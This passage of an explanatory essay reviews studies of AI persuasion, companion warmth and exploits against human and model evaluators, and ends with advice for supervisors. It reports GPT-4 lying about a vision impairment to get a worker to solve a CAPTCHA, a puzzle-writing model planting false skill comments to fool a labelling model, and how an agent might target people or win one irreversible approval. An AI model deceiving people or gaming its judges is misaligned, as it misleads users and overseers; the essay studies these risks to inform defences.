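In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a hidden partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner, either an AI model or a person, was trying to change their mind. The human persuaders included random online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI models changed opinions more than any of these groups did. None of the 318 estimates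 for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested AI models limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
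|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. This is direct evidence that the amount of information an AI can convey matters. An AI agent that had to speak aloud, or write at a person's pace, might have no advantage over a good debater. But the restricted models still changed people's minds as much as the debaters did, so a limit of this kind reduced the AI to the best human level but did not make it harmless.

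Changing someone's mind is an exploit only if the arguments were worse than they seemed. Good arguments should persuade, and an AI that supplies more relevant facts may leave people better informed. But across the groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that listeners treat the amount of information as a sign of a strong case and can't easily check its quality. However, these are correlations, not results from an experiment that varied accuracy, and the researchers say they can't tell from their data why more claims persuade people.

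The researchers also gave the models a strategy that earlier work had found effective, so the experiments don't show what an agent could achieve by testing thousands of approaches and keeping the best. Such an agent could also choose which people to target. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began more opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it, though the second group had less room to move further in favour.

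The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the chat, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. An agent that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, while one that needed a single decision could act before the effect wore off.

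Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the participants were paid to have these conversations, and that platforms control who can message whom. Physical limits on reaching people may therefore constrain an AI agent more than the difficulty of persuading them.

An agent's reachable set also includes whatever people will do when it asks them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get past a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. A researcher suggested hiring a worker online and passed messages between the worker and the model. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Dharna and colleagues stress how much of this the researchers arranged, although the model came up with the lie itself.

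### Companions that people want more than they enjoy

People's liking for company usually leads them into relationships that do them some good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people could come to like an AI model's company without benefiting from it. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that made it warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings, and created five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of that direction. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

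In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, people with a warm version reported more interest in having an AI companion in future and more sadness when conversations ended, about 6 points more on average. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

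Of the five versions, the most appealing was only moderately warm. The warmest did worse, much as gull chicks pecked less at very thick rods. A developer who looked only at first impressions would still have overestimated the benefit of warmth, because the lead in the first conversation was about 50% larger than the 7.4-point average over the month. Companies often train models on people's reactions to brief exchanges, the feedback that most favours warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that warmth had increased, and that the typical 2025 model came fairly close to the moderately warm version.

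Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what people expect from a companion. Four weeks of watching television might not improve wellbeing scores either, but that wouldn't mean the viewers had been deceived. The stronger sign of an exploit is that wanting and liking separated in 23% of participants, whose sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment fell. The warm versions increased this share by only about one person in 23 compared with the cold versions. Much of the general rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may partly reflect the end of a routine.

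The experiment used text on a screen, and the model did not have the goal of making anyone attached. The researchers varied only its warmth, across five preset levels, and didn't adjust it to each person. This was enough to find a version that people enjoyed and grew attached to without measurable benefit. A more thorough search would not necessarily find something far stronger, since people preferred moderate warmth, which suggests that its appeal has a limit.

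### Targets that can check and learn

Many of the exploited evaluators were simple or hurried. A gull chick pecks within seconds of seeing a model, and a wasp can't have its judgement checked. People supervising an AI agent have more options. In the robot claw case, researchers added visual cues that helped viewers judge depth. In a 2024 project that Dharna and colleagues describe, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each required. The first began adding comments that falsely listed skills the puzzle didn't need, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers stopped this by showing the labelling model only the code. Both remedies let the judge work from information that was harder for the agent to fake.

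Such repairs usually come after someone notices a failure, and each one blocks a particular exploit. The NetHack loophole remained in the game through earlier competitions and studies until a better search found it. A supervisor can also become too strict and reject good work because it looks suspicious.

Another defence is to leave the situation, which may be harder for people than for animals. An animal that escaped from a laboratory would go back to normal stimuli, but people live among artificial ones all the time (Harvard Gazette, *Playing on our instincts*, 2010). A capable agent wouldn't have to build a new way to reach people, because phones, shops and advertisements already provide many.

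Learning from an exploit protects the target only if the exploit is tried again. Drongos can get better at recognising cuckoo eggs because cuckoos keep laying them. If an agent needed a supervisor to approve one irreversible action, such as a large payment or the removal of a safeguard, it might have to succeed only once, and the supervisor would discover the exploit too late to stop the action. Supervisors can reduce this advantage by splitting such decisions into reversible stages and having someone who hasn't dealt with the agent check the results of each stage before approving the next.
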